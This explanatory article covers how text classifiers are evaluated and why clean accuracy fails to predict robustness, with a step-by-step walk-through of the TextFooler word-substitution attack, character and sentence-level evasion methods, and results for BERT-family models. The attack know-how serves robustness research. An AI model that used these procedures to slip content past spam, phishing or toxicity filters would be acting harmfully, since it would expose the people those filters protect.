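# Accuracy as a measure of text classifiers and what it misses about adversarial robustness

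## Text classifiers and attacks on them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each message as spam or not spam. Other classifiers sort news stories by topic, identify the language of a page, or decide whether a review is positive or negative, a task called sentiment analysis. Developers usually compare classifiers by accuracy, the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly. People wrote these test texts without a classifier in mind. Spammers, however, reword their messages until something gets past the filter. Researchers imitate them with attacks, procedures that search for a small change to a text that makes the classifier mislabel it.

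### From text to label

Most classifiers learn from examples. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how this is usually done. People label a set of training texts by hand, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called weights, so that its outputs fit those labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label when it is given a new text. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, and a larger logit means stronger evidence for that label.

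A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For each label k it raises the constant e to the power of that label's logit, z_k, and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all K labels:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The fifth logit is only 2.0 above the next highest, but its label gets about three quarters of the total probability because the exponential magnifies the differences between logits.

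Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the one-line film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It computes logits of 2.0 for negative and 0.5 for positive (the numbers are invented). Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, and the classifier outputs the more probable label, negative. Its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, is 0.82. Softmax does not guarantee that a classifier with a confidence of 0.82 is right 82 percent of the time.

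The label alone leaves out most of this. If someone edits the review and the probability of negative drops to 0.55, the label stays the same. A person who sees only labels learns that the edit was not enough, but needs the probabilities to see that it brought the label closer to changing.

### The architectures that researchers compare

Classifiers with quite different architectures can produce logits. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested three designs that still appear in comparisons. WordCNN is a convolutional network. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and slides small pattern detectors along the text. Each detector covers three, four or five neighbouring words, so the network can pick up a telling phrase wherever it occurs. WordLSTM is a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and keeps a running summary; the version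 in this study did so in both directions. BERT, from 2018, is an encoder transformer. It computes a vector for every word or word fragment using all the others, on both sides. BERT first learns by filling in masked words in large amounts of unlabelled text. Users then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own labelled texts.

An encoder classifier condenses the text into a single vector h. In the last step, a matrix W with one row per label turns h into logits, and softmax(Wh) gives the label probabilities (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Generative or Discriminative?*).

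A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, has no such row of weights for "negative". It predicts what text comes next, so the user has to present the classification as text to complete. For some of their models, Kasa and colleagues add the words "The label is" after the text and have the model supply the next word, choosing only from the permitted labels. A user of a ready-made chat model asks for a label in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that the user then has to extract an answer from the output, using either the generated text or, where the provider exposes them, the probabilities of individual tokens (words or word fragments). The generated text gives a label without a measure of confidence.

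Prompting has not replaced older designs. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders perform as well or better, and they are faster and cheaper. Studies of attacks therefore tend to cover the full range of designs. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attacks WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, the lighter BERT variants ALBERT and DistilBERT, and the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

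### Goal, allowed changes and access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning attacks, which tamper with a classifier's training data, from evasion attacks, which can change only the inputs to a classifier that is already trained. The attacks on text classifiers that matter for accuracy on a test set are evasion attacks. A full description of an evasion attack includes its goal, the changes it is allowed to make and its access to the model.

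An attacker may want the classifier to give any wrong label or one particular wrong label. With only two labels, these goals are the same. An adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier gets wrong, although it got the original right. Attack software usually skips texts that the classifier already mislabels, since there is no correct label to change.

The allowed changes are the set of altered texts that an attack may use. *TextAttack* (2020), which introduced an open-source library of text attacks, splits every attack into four components, two of which determine this set. A transformation generates altered texts, for example by replacing a word with one of its neighbours in a space of word vectors. Constraints then remove some of them, for example those in which the new word is a different part of speech or the meaning of the sentence has changed too much. The other two components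 are the goal and the search method, which determines what to try and in what order. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) formally defines the set as the search space S(x), which contains every text x′ that the transformation can produce from an original text x and that satisfies all the constraints. A longer synonym list or a looser similarity threshold enlarges S(x), which gives the attacker more altered texts to choose from.

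Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With full access, including the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which indicate how the classifier's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, cites HotFlip as the standard example. HotFlip uses gradients to pick the character or word swap that should raise the error most. An attacker without the model can still query it by sending it a text and receiving its output, which may include probabilities or just the label. Vassilev and colleagues consider query attacks the most practical because these attacks need only the interface that every user has. They justify studying attackers with full knowledge of the model as a test against the worst case.

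Attacks that see only labels have to work differently because they get no sign of progress until the label changes. Liang and colleagues explain that many of them begin with a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label, then work back towards the original. Their own method starts from the original and uses queries to find the words that keep the label from changing. They also compared attacks under a limit of 100 queries. Such a limit is realistic because a live service may charge for queries or block someone who sends too many.

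### Characters, words and sentences

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (natural language processing), sort attacks by the size of the unit they alter. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, give the example of a prize message to a "valued netw0rk cust0mer". Goyal and colleagues also report a case in which extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating comments. The main weakness of character-level attacks is that a spell-checker catches many of the changes.

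Word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words, and a spell-checker can't catch a correctly spelled synonym. The replacements may come from a thesaurus or from word vectors. The BAE attack gets them from a masked language model, which proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence. Sentence-level attacks include *destroR*, which regenerates the whole sentence by paraphrasing it or by translating it into another language and back. Other attacks leave the original wording alone and add a sentence. Some attacks combine methods, such as TextBugger, which uses both misspellings and synonyms.

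### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, works on words and needs the classifier's probabilities but not its internals. It has become a standard baseline for later attacks. It starts from a correctly labelled text and first finds out which words the label depends on. To do so it deletes one word at a time, queries the classifier on the remainder and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If F_Y(X) is the probability of the correct label Y for the text X, the importance of a word w is

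I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Suppose that deleting "contrived" from the film review lowers the probability of the negative label from 0.82 to 0.60, while deleting "cast" lowers it only to 0.81. The importance scores are 0.22 and 0.01, so "contrived" ranks near the top. When deleting one word flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in the probability of the new label, which raises that word's score further. The ranking excludes function words like "the" because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

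TextFooler then goes down the list and looks for substitutes. For each word, it collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. (Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two vectors point the same way.) It discards candidates that are a different part of speech and puts each remaining one into the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the old and new sentences into vectors, which are used to score how close the sentences are in meaning. TextFooler discards candidates that score below a preset threshold.

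The classifier labels the sentence with each remaining substitute, using one query per substitute. If any substitutes change the label, TextFooler chooses the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if TextFooler reaches the end of its word list without changing the label.

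Against WordLSTM, the procedure changed the review to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." Replacing three words changed the label from negative to positive. Most readers would presumably still take it for a bad review, but the procedure cannot confirm this, because its similarity score is only the output of another model.

TextFooler needs at most 413 queries to attack this 12-word review. Ranking the words takes 13 queries, one for the untouched text and one for each deletion. Eight of the words carry content, and testing 50 candidates for each would add at most 400 more. If each of those eight words could stay as it is or be replaced by any of 50 synonyms, there would be 51 to the eighth power, or about 46 trillion, possible combinations. The similarity and grammar checks would remove a great many of them, but TextFooler still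 tests only a tiny part of what its rules allow.

### Why there is no invisible change to a text

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from work on images, although the problem appeared early in text. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels correctly. When faint noise is added, the classifier labels it an airliner with very high confidence, though the two pictures look the same to the human eye.

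Such a trick depends on what an image is. Pixels are numbers on a nearly continuous scale, so an attacker can nudge thousands of them by amounts too small to see, and the gradient gives the direction for every nudge. Words come in no such fine steps. No word lies one percent of the way from "contrived" to something else; the smallest available change is a misspelling or a different word, and either is in plain view. Two texts that nobody could tell apart, TextAttack observes, would have to be the same text. (Look-alike letters from other alphabets come close to an exception, though software can find and replace them.)

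Attacks on text therefore have to use altered text that only resembles the original. It may look almost the same, as with a typo, or mean the same, as with a synonym or a paraphrase. Either kind of resemblance is open to dispute, unlike an imperceptible change to a photograph. A picture of a pig still shows a pig after faint noise is added, but the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. So researchers have no agreed scale for the size of a change to a text, and each attack defines its own set of allowed changes. Whichever set a researcher picks, a measure of robustness has to show how often the classifier is right when someone has chosen the text to make it wrong.

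## How accuracy is computed and why classifiers are compared by it

To measure accuracy, a researcher runs a classifier on test texts that people have already labelled and counts how often the two labels agree. Call the texts x_1 to x_N, the human labels y_1 to y_N, and the classifier's label for a text f(x_i). The indicator 1[f(x_i) = y_i] equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Accuracy is the mean of the indicator:

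accuracy = (1/N) × {1[f(x_1) = y_1] + … + 1[f(x_N) = y_N]}

Clean accuracy is accuracy measured on texts that nobody has altered. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) measured it for BERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. BERT labelled 1,667 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly, so its clean accuracy was 91.54 percent.

People have already labelled those 1,821 sentences, so the classifier's accuracy on them is useful as an estimate. If the sentences are a random sample from some source, it estimates the probability that the classifier will correctly label another sentence from that source. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the estimate depends on how common each class is in the data. It also depends on the next sentence being drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a sentence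 that someone picks because the classifier gets it wrong.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy treats all errors alike. A confusion matrix separates them by counting each combination of true label and assigned label. Suppose a spam filter processes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam (the numbers are invented):

| | Actually spam | Actually legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spam | 60 | 15 |
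| Labelled legitimate | 40 | 885 |

The filter labels 60 spam messages and 885 legitimate ones correctly, so its accuracy on the 1,000 messages is 94.5 percent. That is only 4.5 percentage points higher than the score of a program that labels every message legitimate.

Precision is the share of messages labelled spam that are spam, here 60 out of 75, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly labels spam, 15 out of 900, or 1.7 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 68.6 percent. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of only 18 percent, with a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 10 percent.

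If the same filter ran on an inbox where half the mail is spam and handled each kind of message as before, its recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its accuracy would fall to 79.2 percent and its precision would rise to 97.3 percent. That accuracy is the average of the filter's recall on spam (60 percent) and on legitimate mail (98.3 percent). This average is called macro recall, and Opitz shows that it always equals the accuracy a classifier would have if every class were equally common. Macro F1, which many papers report, is likewise the plain average of the F1 scores for the separate classes.

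### The case for accuracy

Spam is a poor fit for accuracy because it is rare in the example. The sets on which researchers usually compare text classifiers don't have this problem:

| Dataset | Texts | Test texts | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 1,821 | 912 negative, 909 positive |
| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | Sentences from film reviews | 1,066 | 533 of each |
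| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 25,000 | 12,500 of each |
| AG News | News items on four topics | 7,600 | 1,900 of each |

A classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 50 percent on the three film review datasets and 25 percent on AG News. Because the classes are so evenly sized, accuracy and macro recall are nearly equal. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* lists identical accuracy and macro recall for every model on IMDB and AG News.

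Even when the classes are balanced, accuracy may be the wrong measure, because one kind of error may be worse than the other. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) describes a factory that must sort electronic components into long-lived and short-lived ones, half of each. Classifier A is right 62 percent of the time and classifier B 75 percent. But A accepts a short-lived part as long-lived in 15 percent of all cases, and B does so in 18 percent. B is more accurate because it rejects long-lived parts far less often (7 percent of all cases against 23). If accepting a short-lived part costs more than about 5.3 times as much as rejecting a long-lived one, A is the cheaper classifier. The difference between the two kinds of error matters a great deal for a spam filter, but there is no obvious difference for film reviews, where calling a good review bad is no worse than the reverse.

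Accuracy is also attractive because it requires only labels from a classifier. A support vector machine, an older design that separates classes with a boundary in a space of text features such as word counts, produces a signed distance from that boundary. BERT produces probabilities, and a chat model produces an answer. Each of these outputs yields a label that is right or wrong. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) used accuracy to compare logistic regression, fine-tuned BERT, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and several prompted language models on 32 datasets in eight languages. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, had a higher average accuracy on the sentiment of tweets than either fine-tuned model.

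Accuracy puts classifiers of different designs on the same scale, but a language model's accuracy also depends on its prompt and the rules for reading its answer. Some of the prompted models that Vajjala and Shimangaud tested added an explanation to the label up to 10 percent of the time, although the prompt told them not to, and those answers were counted as errors. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on SST-2 from 87.00 to 90.46 percent.

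The same formula for accuracy also works for any number of labels. One of the 22 datasets in the *BTZSC* benchmark (Aarab, 2026), for example, has bank customers' queries divided into 77 intents. Precision and recall require choosing a class or averaging over classes, and the averaging causes confusion. Two different formulas are called macro F1, and Opitz cites a proof that their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team in a 2023 competition developed its system without realising that the organisers used the other formula.

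The same accuracy can mean different things depending on the number of labels. Random guessing gets 50 percent with two labels and 1.3 percent with 77. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), the best model puts 95.0 percent of 1,000 texts in the right broad category but only 48.2 percent in the right subcategory. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which classes a model classifies poorly, as the paper acknowledges.

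Habit explains much of the remaining use of accuracy. Aarab reports accuracy because it "remains the most common headline number", although macro F1 is the main measure in his benchmark. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification competitions in SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, and found that 73.8 percent gave no argument for their choice of metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Macro F1 was the most common choice in that sample, so researchers use other metrics out of habit too.

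Using the same measure as earlier papers lets readers compare new results with older ones, but only if the test texts are also the same. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* tests on 10,103 items under the name SST-2, while Wang and Lin use 1,821 sentences. Fine-tuned BERT scores 94.49 percent on the larger set and 91.54 percent on the smaller. A table that combined these figures would show a gain of about three points between two versions of the same model.

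### Whether another metric would change the ranking

Vajjala and Shimangaud considered reporting macro F1 alongside accuracy because two of their four tasks have uneven classes. They dropped the idea after finding that the approach with the higher accuracy always had the higher macro F1, which is the best practical argument for reporting accuracy alone.

Opitz found the opposite in a SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, with three labels and 37 entries. The organisers ranked the systems by macro recall, and two systems tied for first place at 68.1 percent. Ranked by accuracy, the fifth-place system would have won with 66.4 percent. Its recalls on the three classes were also more even, at 69.8, 64.0 and 66.8 percent, compared with 87.8, 51.4 and 65.2 percent for one of the winners.

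The two findings are compatible. Vajjala and Shimangaud compared whole approaches, which were often several points apart, and a gap that large tends to remain when the metric changes. The eight best systems in the tweet contest were within about three points of one another in accuracy, close enough for the choice of metric to determine the winner. Opitz recommends publishing both accuracy and macro recall, plus the recall for each class if there are only a few. On a balanced set like IMDB, macro recall would add almost nothing to accuracy, but per-class recall would still show whether a classifier favored one class.

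### Sampling error

Even with the right metric, a score from a limited number of texts is only an estimate. If the classifier has probability p of labelling each text correctly, and the N test texts are independent draws, the standard error of the accuracy is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / N]

For BERT on SST-2, p is about 0.9154 and N is 1,821, which gives a standard error of 0.65 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.3 points, either way, from 90.3 to 92.8 percent. If the test were repeated many times with fresh sentences, about 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true probability.

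The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test texts, so halving it takes four times as many texts. At an accuracy of 94 percent, the margin is about 0.5 points on the 7,600 texts of AG News and 0.3 on the 25,000 of IMDB. On Rotten Tomatoes, where BERT scores 85.55 percent on 1,066 sentences, it is 2.1 points. Wang and Lin object that studies of attacks often use only a small part of the test set. On a random sample of 500 SST-2 sentences, the margin for BERT would be 2.4 points.

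Few papers report such intervals. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* gives accuracies of 79.9 percent for Claude Opus 4 (interval 77.3 to 82.3) and 76.9 percent for GPT-5 (74.2 to 79.4). The intervals overlap despite a three-point lead on 1,000 texts. Wang and Lin quote an earlier study's accuracy of 98 percent for ChatGPT on SST-2, well above BERT's. All the ChatGPT scores they quote are even numbers, which would fit a sample of only 50 texts. If that was the sample size, the 95 percent interval for the 98 percent score would run from about 89 to almost 100.

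Many papers print a number after a ± sign, but it often measures something other than sampling error. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports an accuracy of 96.45 ± 0.01 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IMDB. The 0.01 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same 12,500 reviews, so it shows how repeatable the answers are. A different set of 12,500 reviews could easily change the score by 0.3 points.

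### Paired tests

Two classifiers may differ in accuracy even if their confidence intervals overlap. Comparing the intervals treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples, but both classifiers are usually tested on the same texts, and a text that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the texts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong.

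McNemar's test is the standard one for accuracy. Let b be the number of texts that only classifier A gets right, and c the number that only classifier B gets right. If the two have the same true accuracy, each of these b + c texts is equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance alone about 5 percent of the time. When b + c is small, researchers use the exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

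In Wang and Lin's results, BERT trained with a defence called PGD, which adds worst-case shifts to the word vectors during training, has a clean accuracy of 92.64 percent on SST-2. It classifies 20 more sentences correctly than plain BERT. If only the PGD version is right on 40 sentences and only plain BERT is right on 20, χ² is 400/60, or 6.7, and a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. If the split is 80 to 60, the gap is still 20 sentences, but χ² is 400/140, or 2.9, and the evidence for a real difference is weak. A table of accuracies doesn't include these counts, so a reader needs the classifiers' individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

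McNemar's test also compares two trained models rather than their designs. Training the same design again from a different random starting point gives a slightly different classifier. On AG News, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports a mean accuracy of 94.62 percent for RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and 94.42 percent for BERT, each over three training runs. The gap is about eight of the 3,800 test texts, and runs of a single design differ by nearly as much.

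Differences this small are common at the top of a leaderboard, where ranking also biases the top score upward. If ten equally good classifiers were each tested on a separate set the size of SST-2's, the highest score would on average be about a percentage point above that classifier's true accuracy, purely by chance. Using the same test set for all ten reduces this bias but does not remove it. Wang and Lin tested nine versions of BERT on SST-2, one undefended and eight with different defences. Eight of the nine had clean accuracies between 91.2 and 92.7 percent, a range too narrow to justify choosing among them by clean accuracy.

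### Encoders and language models in 2025 and 2026

On the standard sets, neither fine-tuned encoders nor prompted language models lead everywhere. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* has the most direct recent comparison. These are the best macro F1 scores on each side, in percent:

| Dataset | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.84 | 96.48 |
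| SST-2 (10,103 items) | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 99.40 | 98.83 |

The language models it tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have successors, so prompting may achieve better results in late 2026 than the right-hand column shows.

The same split between sentiment and topic appears in other studies. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that GPT-4, given no examples, beat a trained classifier on sentiment but lost on topics and voice assistant commands. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, while most lost to it on genre and topic. It attributes the losses to label sets that follow specific guidelines. This is plausible because any fluent reader can recognize a negative review, but the makers of a dataset have to decide whether a story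 about a software company's profits belongs under business or technology, and an encoder learns their decision from thousands of examples.

On specialised tasks, fine-tuned encoders sometimes beat prompted language models and sometimes lose to them. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) classified descriptions of political violence and found that every fine-tuned model beat every prompted one. The best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored nearly 14 points below the leading encoder. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly beat every fine-tuned encoder on macro F1. The encoders were trained on fewer than a thousand sentences, and one encoder set-up scored zero on anger, fear and surprise. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six difficult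 datasets and found that BERT-like models often won, particularly where surface patterns reveal the label. Language models did better where a task needed deeper interpretation or knowledge of the world.

These comparisons mix differences in architecture with differences in training, since the encoders have been trained on the task and the language models usually have not. To isolate the effect of architecture, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained encoders and generative models with the same recipe. The encoders were better at classification, and one with 400 million weights outperformed a generative model with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But generative models can be much larger, and they can also be fine-tuned. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) fine-tuned both kinds, and the generative models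 did better, with GPT-4 reaching an F1 of 96.4 percent. The best system in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* is also a fine-tuned generative model. It scored 15 points higher than the best prompted one, although the paper was written by the system's developer. On this evidence, training on the task's own labels matters more than the choice of architecture.

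Without such training, scores are much lower. On his 22 datasets, Aarab tested 38 models that had not been fine-tuned on those tasks. The best model, a reranker (built to score how well a document matches a search query), had an average macro F1 of 0.72. Language models with 4 to 12 billion weights reached 0.67 at most.

### Wrong labels and familiar test texts

Accuracy measures agreement with the labels in the test set, and some of those labels may be wrong. If 3 percent of the SST-2 test labels were wrong, a classifier that was right about every sentence would score 97 percent, and one that scored 98 percent would have to match some of the wrong labels. Three percent of the 1,821 test sentences is about 55, nearly three times the gap between plain BERT and the PGD version.

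Such errors need not cancel out when classifiers are compared. A fine-tuned encoder learns from labels produced by the same process as the test labels, so it can pick up the annotators' habits along with their good judgements. A prompted model has only the names of the labels and perhaps a few examples. Some of the encoders' three-point lead on AG News may therefore reflect knowledge of how that dataset labels borderline stories, which would help little on another publisher's news. On sets like DBpedia, the best encoders get only about 40 of 7,000 texts wrong, so a few wrong labels can change how they rank.

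Test texts can also turn up in a model's training data. Accuracy estimates performance on new text only if the test texts are new to the model, and the standard sets have been on the web for years. Aarab avoided models whose developers list his datasets as training tasks, but he concedes that undocumented overlap may remain, because developers often describe only part of their training data. The risk is greater for large language models than for BERT, which was originally trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. This makes the large language models' 1.6-point lead on IMDB hard to interpret, since their training data may have included some of those reviews and even their ratings. But the same models trail on AG News, which has also been public for years, so exposure alone does not produce a high score.

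## Why accuracy on unaltered text does not predict accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy measures how often a classifier correctly labels texts in their original wording. An attacker can change the wording and needs to find only one version that the classifier mislabels. A classifier can therefore label nearly all texts correctly as written and still mislabel some rewording of almost every one.

### The average case and the worst case

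Clean accuracy is the mean of the indicator 1[f(x_i) = y_i] over the N test texts. Robust accuracy puts a minimum inside that average. If S(x_i) is the set of allowed changes to x_i, counting the original text as a member, then

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σ min over x′ in S(x_i) of 1[f(x′) = y_i]

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier labels every version in S(x_i) correctly, and one error anywhere makes it 0. (The formula assumes that y_i is still the right label for every version, which real attacks do not guarantee.)

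A test on unaltered text covers only one version of each text, and the number of possible versions grows exponentially with length. Yoo and Qi (2021) state in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that an attack with M substitutes for each of n words can produce (M + 1)^n − 1 altered texts. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has six options at each position, counting the original word, which gives 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions. A classifier that labelled a thousand of them per second would need about 116,000 years to finish.

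Suppose the classifier misclassifies one in a million of these versions. Its accuracy over them is 99.9999 percent, but an attacker can still choose from 3.7 billion versions that it gets wrong.

A test set is not a random sample of the texts an attacker can write. Reviewers presumably write "contrived situations" far more often than "engineered circumstances", so the second phrase is rare in both training and test sets. A classifier can therefore misinterpret that phrase with little effect on its accuracy on unaltered text.

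*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the effect of an attack can depend on which words it changes. Altering smishing messages (phishing by text message) without regard to which words the classifier relied on lowered the F1 scores of two transformers by less than 3 percent of their clean values. Making the same kinds of change to at most ten tokens per message, chosen for their large attention weights (the numbers that set how much each token contributes to the classifier's internal vectors), lowered F1 by as much as 35 percent. A worst-case attack would lower it further, because attention weights are only a rough guide to which tokens matter.

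### Two kinds of robust error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts. A text adds to robust error if the classifier mislabels at least one version in S(x). Either it mislabels the original, or it labels the original correctly and mislabels some other version. No text belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

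Pr[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x)] = Pr[f(x) ≠ y] + Pr[f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x)]

The first term on the right is clean error. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the second boundary error, because the texts it counts lie so close to the boundary between two labels that an allowed change can move them across it.

Clean accuracy determines clean error exactly, but it sets just an upper limit on boundary error, because an attacker can only flip texts that the classifier got right. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 95 percent may therefore have a robust accuracy anywhere from zero to 95 percent.

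A program that labels every sentence positive has no boundary error, because no rewording changes its answer. Its clean accuracy and robust accuracy on SST-2 are both 49.9 percent. BERT has a clean accuracy of 91.54 percent on the same sentences but is less robust than this program, with only 6.59 percent still correctly labelled after TextFooler attacks them. Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama 3 8B out of their comparison because these models had poor clean accuracy in preliminary tests, and a good score under attack would have been misleading without that context.

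Their results for three undefended encoders on SST-2 show how the two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT and RoBERTa. All figures are percentages of the 1,821 test sentences:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 8.46 | 6.21 | 4.78 |
| Right at first, then flipped by TextFooler | 84.95 | 85.99 | 86.65 |
| Total | 93.41 | 92.20 | 91.43 |

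DeBERTa makes just over half as many errors as BERT on the original sentences. But TextFooler flips more of DeBERTa's correct answers than of BERT's, which cancels almost half of the improvement. The middle row is a lower bound on boundary error, because TextFooler may miss changes that would flip an answer.

### Whether the more accurate model is also the more robust

Clean accuracy could still be useful if it ranked classifiers in the same order as accuracy under attack. We can check this on four datasets using Wang and Lin's undefended models. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another.

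| Dataset | Test | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Clean | 91.54 | 93.79 | 95.22 |
| | TextFooler | 6.59 | 7.80 | 8.57 |
| | TextBugger | 28.08 | 31.52 | 39.65 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Clean | 85.55 | 88.65 | 90.71 |
| | TextFooler | 3.94 | 6.75 | 9.94 |
| | TextBugger | 22.80 | 31.80 | 34.24 |
| MRPC | Clean | 84.40 | 86.96 | 87.94 |
| | TextFooler | 2.32 | 6.09 | 2.96 |
| | TextBugger | 3.25 | 9.57 | 9.86 |
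| SciTail | Clean | 92.80 | 93.60 | 95.53 |
| | TextFooler | 44.45 | 42.80 | 47.04 |
| | TextBugger | 32.22 | 31.70 | 33.82 |

On the two sets of film reviews, the models rank in the same order by accuracy before and after both attacks. The evidence is weaker on SST-2 than on Rotten Tomatoes. After the TextFooler attack on SST-2, BERT classifies 120 sentences correctly, RoBERTa 142 and DeBERTa 156. Only the gap between BERT and DeBERTa is larger than sampling error would readily explain.

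On MRPC, DeBERTa has the highest accuracy on unaltered text but classifies only 51 pairs correctly under TextFooler, compared with RoBERTa's 105. DeBERTa's lead of about one point on unaltered text is within sampling error, so the two models are best treated as about equally accurate there. RoBERTa's lead under TextFooler is well outside sampling error. Under TextBugger, the two models are level.

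The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa also reverses on SciTail, but sampling error could explain the margins. DeBERTa is clearly more accurate than BERT on the original SciTail texts, yet their results under TextFooler are too close to establish that DeBERTa is more robust.

Yoo and Qi's older experiments, which also used TextFooler, show a clearer reversal. On IMDB, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on unaltered text (95.26 percent against 93.97), but 95.2 percent of the attacks on RoBERTa succeeded, compared with 85.0 percent of those on BERT. RoBERTa was also more accurate on Yelp, a set of business reviews, but attacks succeeded 74.5 percent of the time against RoBERTa and 55.9 percent against BERT. Each success rate comes from a sample of 1,000 test texts, so gaps of 10 and 19 points are too large to be chance. However, a different attack, A2T, succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against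 BERT on both datasets.

The two studies have conflicting results on Rotten Tomatoes. RoBERTa withstands TextFooler better than BERT does in Wang and Lin's results, but in Yoo and Qi's, the attack flips RoBERTa's predictions slightly more often than BERT's, 94.4 percent of the time versus 91.6. The models, dataset and attack have the same names in both papers, so the conflict must come from differences in training or attack settings, which accuracy on unaltered text does not show.

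The most direct evidence comes from holding clean accuracy constant. Four of Wang and Lin's DeBERTa models, trained in different ways, label exactly 1,734 of the 1,821 SST-2 sentences correctly:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding-X | 95.22 | 7.36 | 31.74 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.22 | 8.57 | 39.65 |
| FreeLB | 95.22 | 10.32 | 44.10 |
| Label smoothing | 95.22 | 22.24 | 54.48 |

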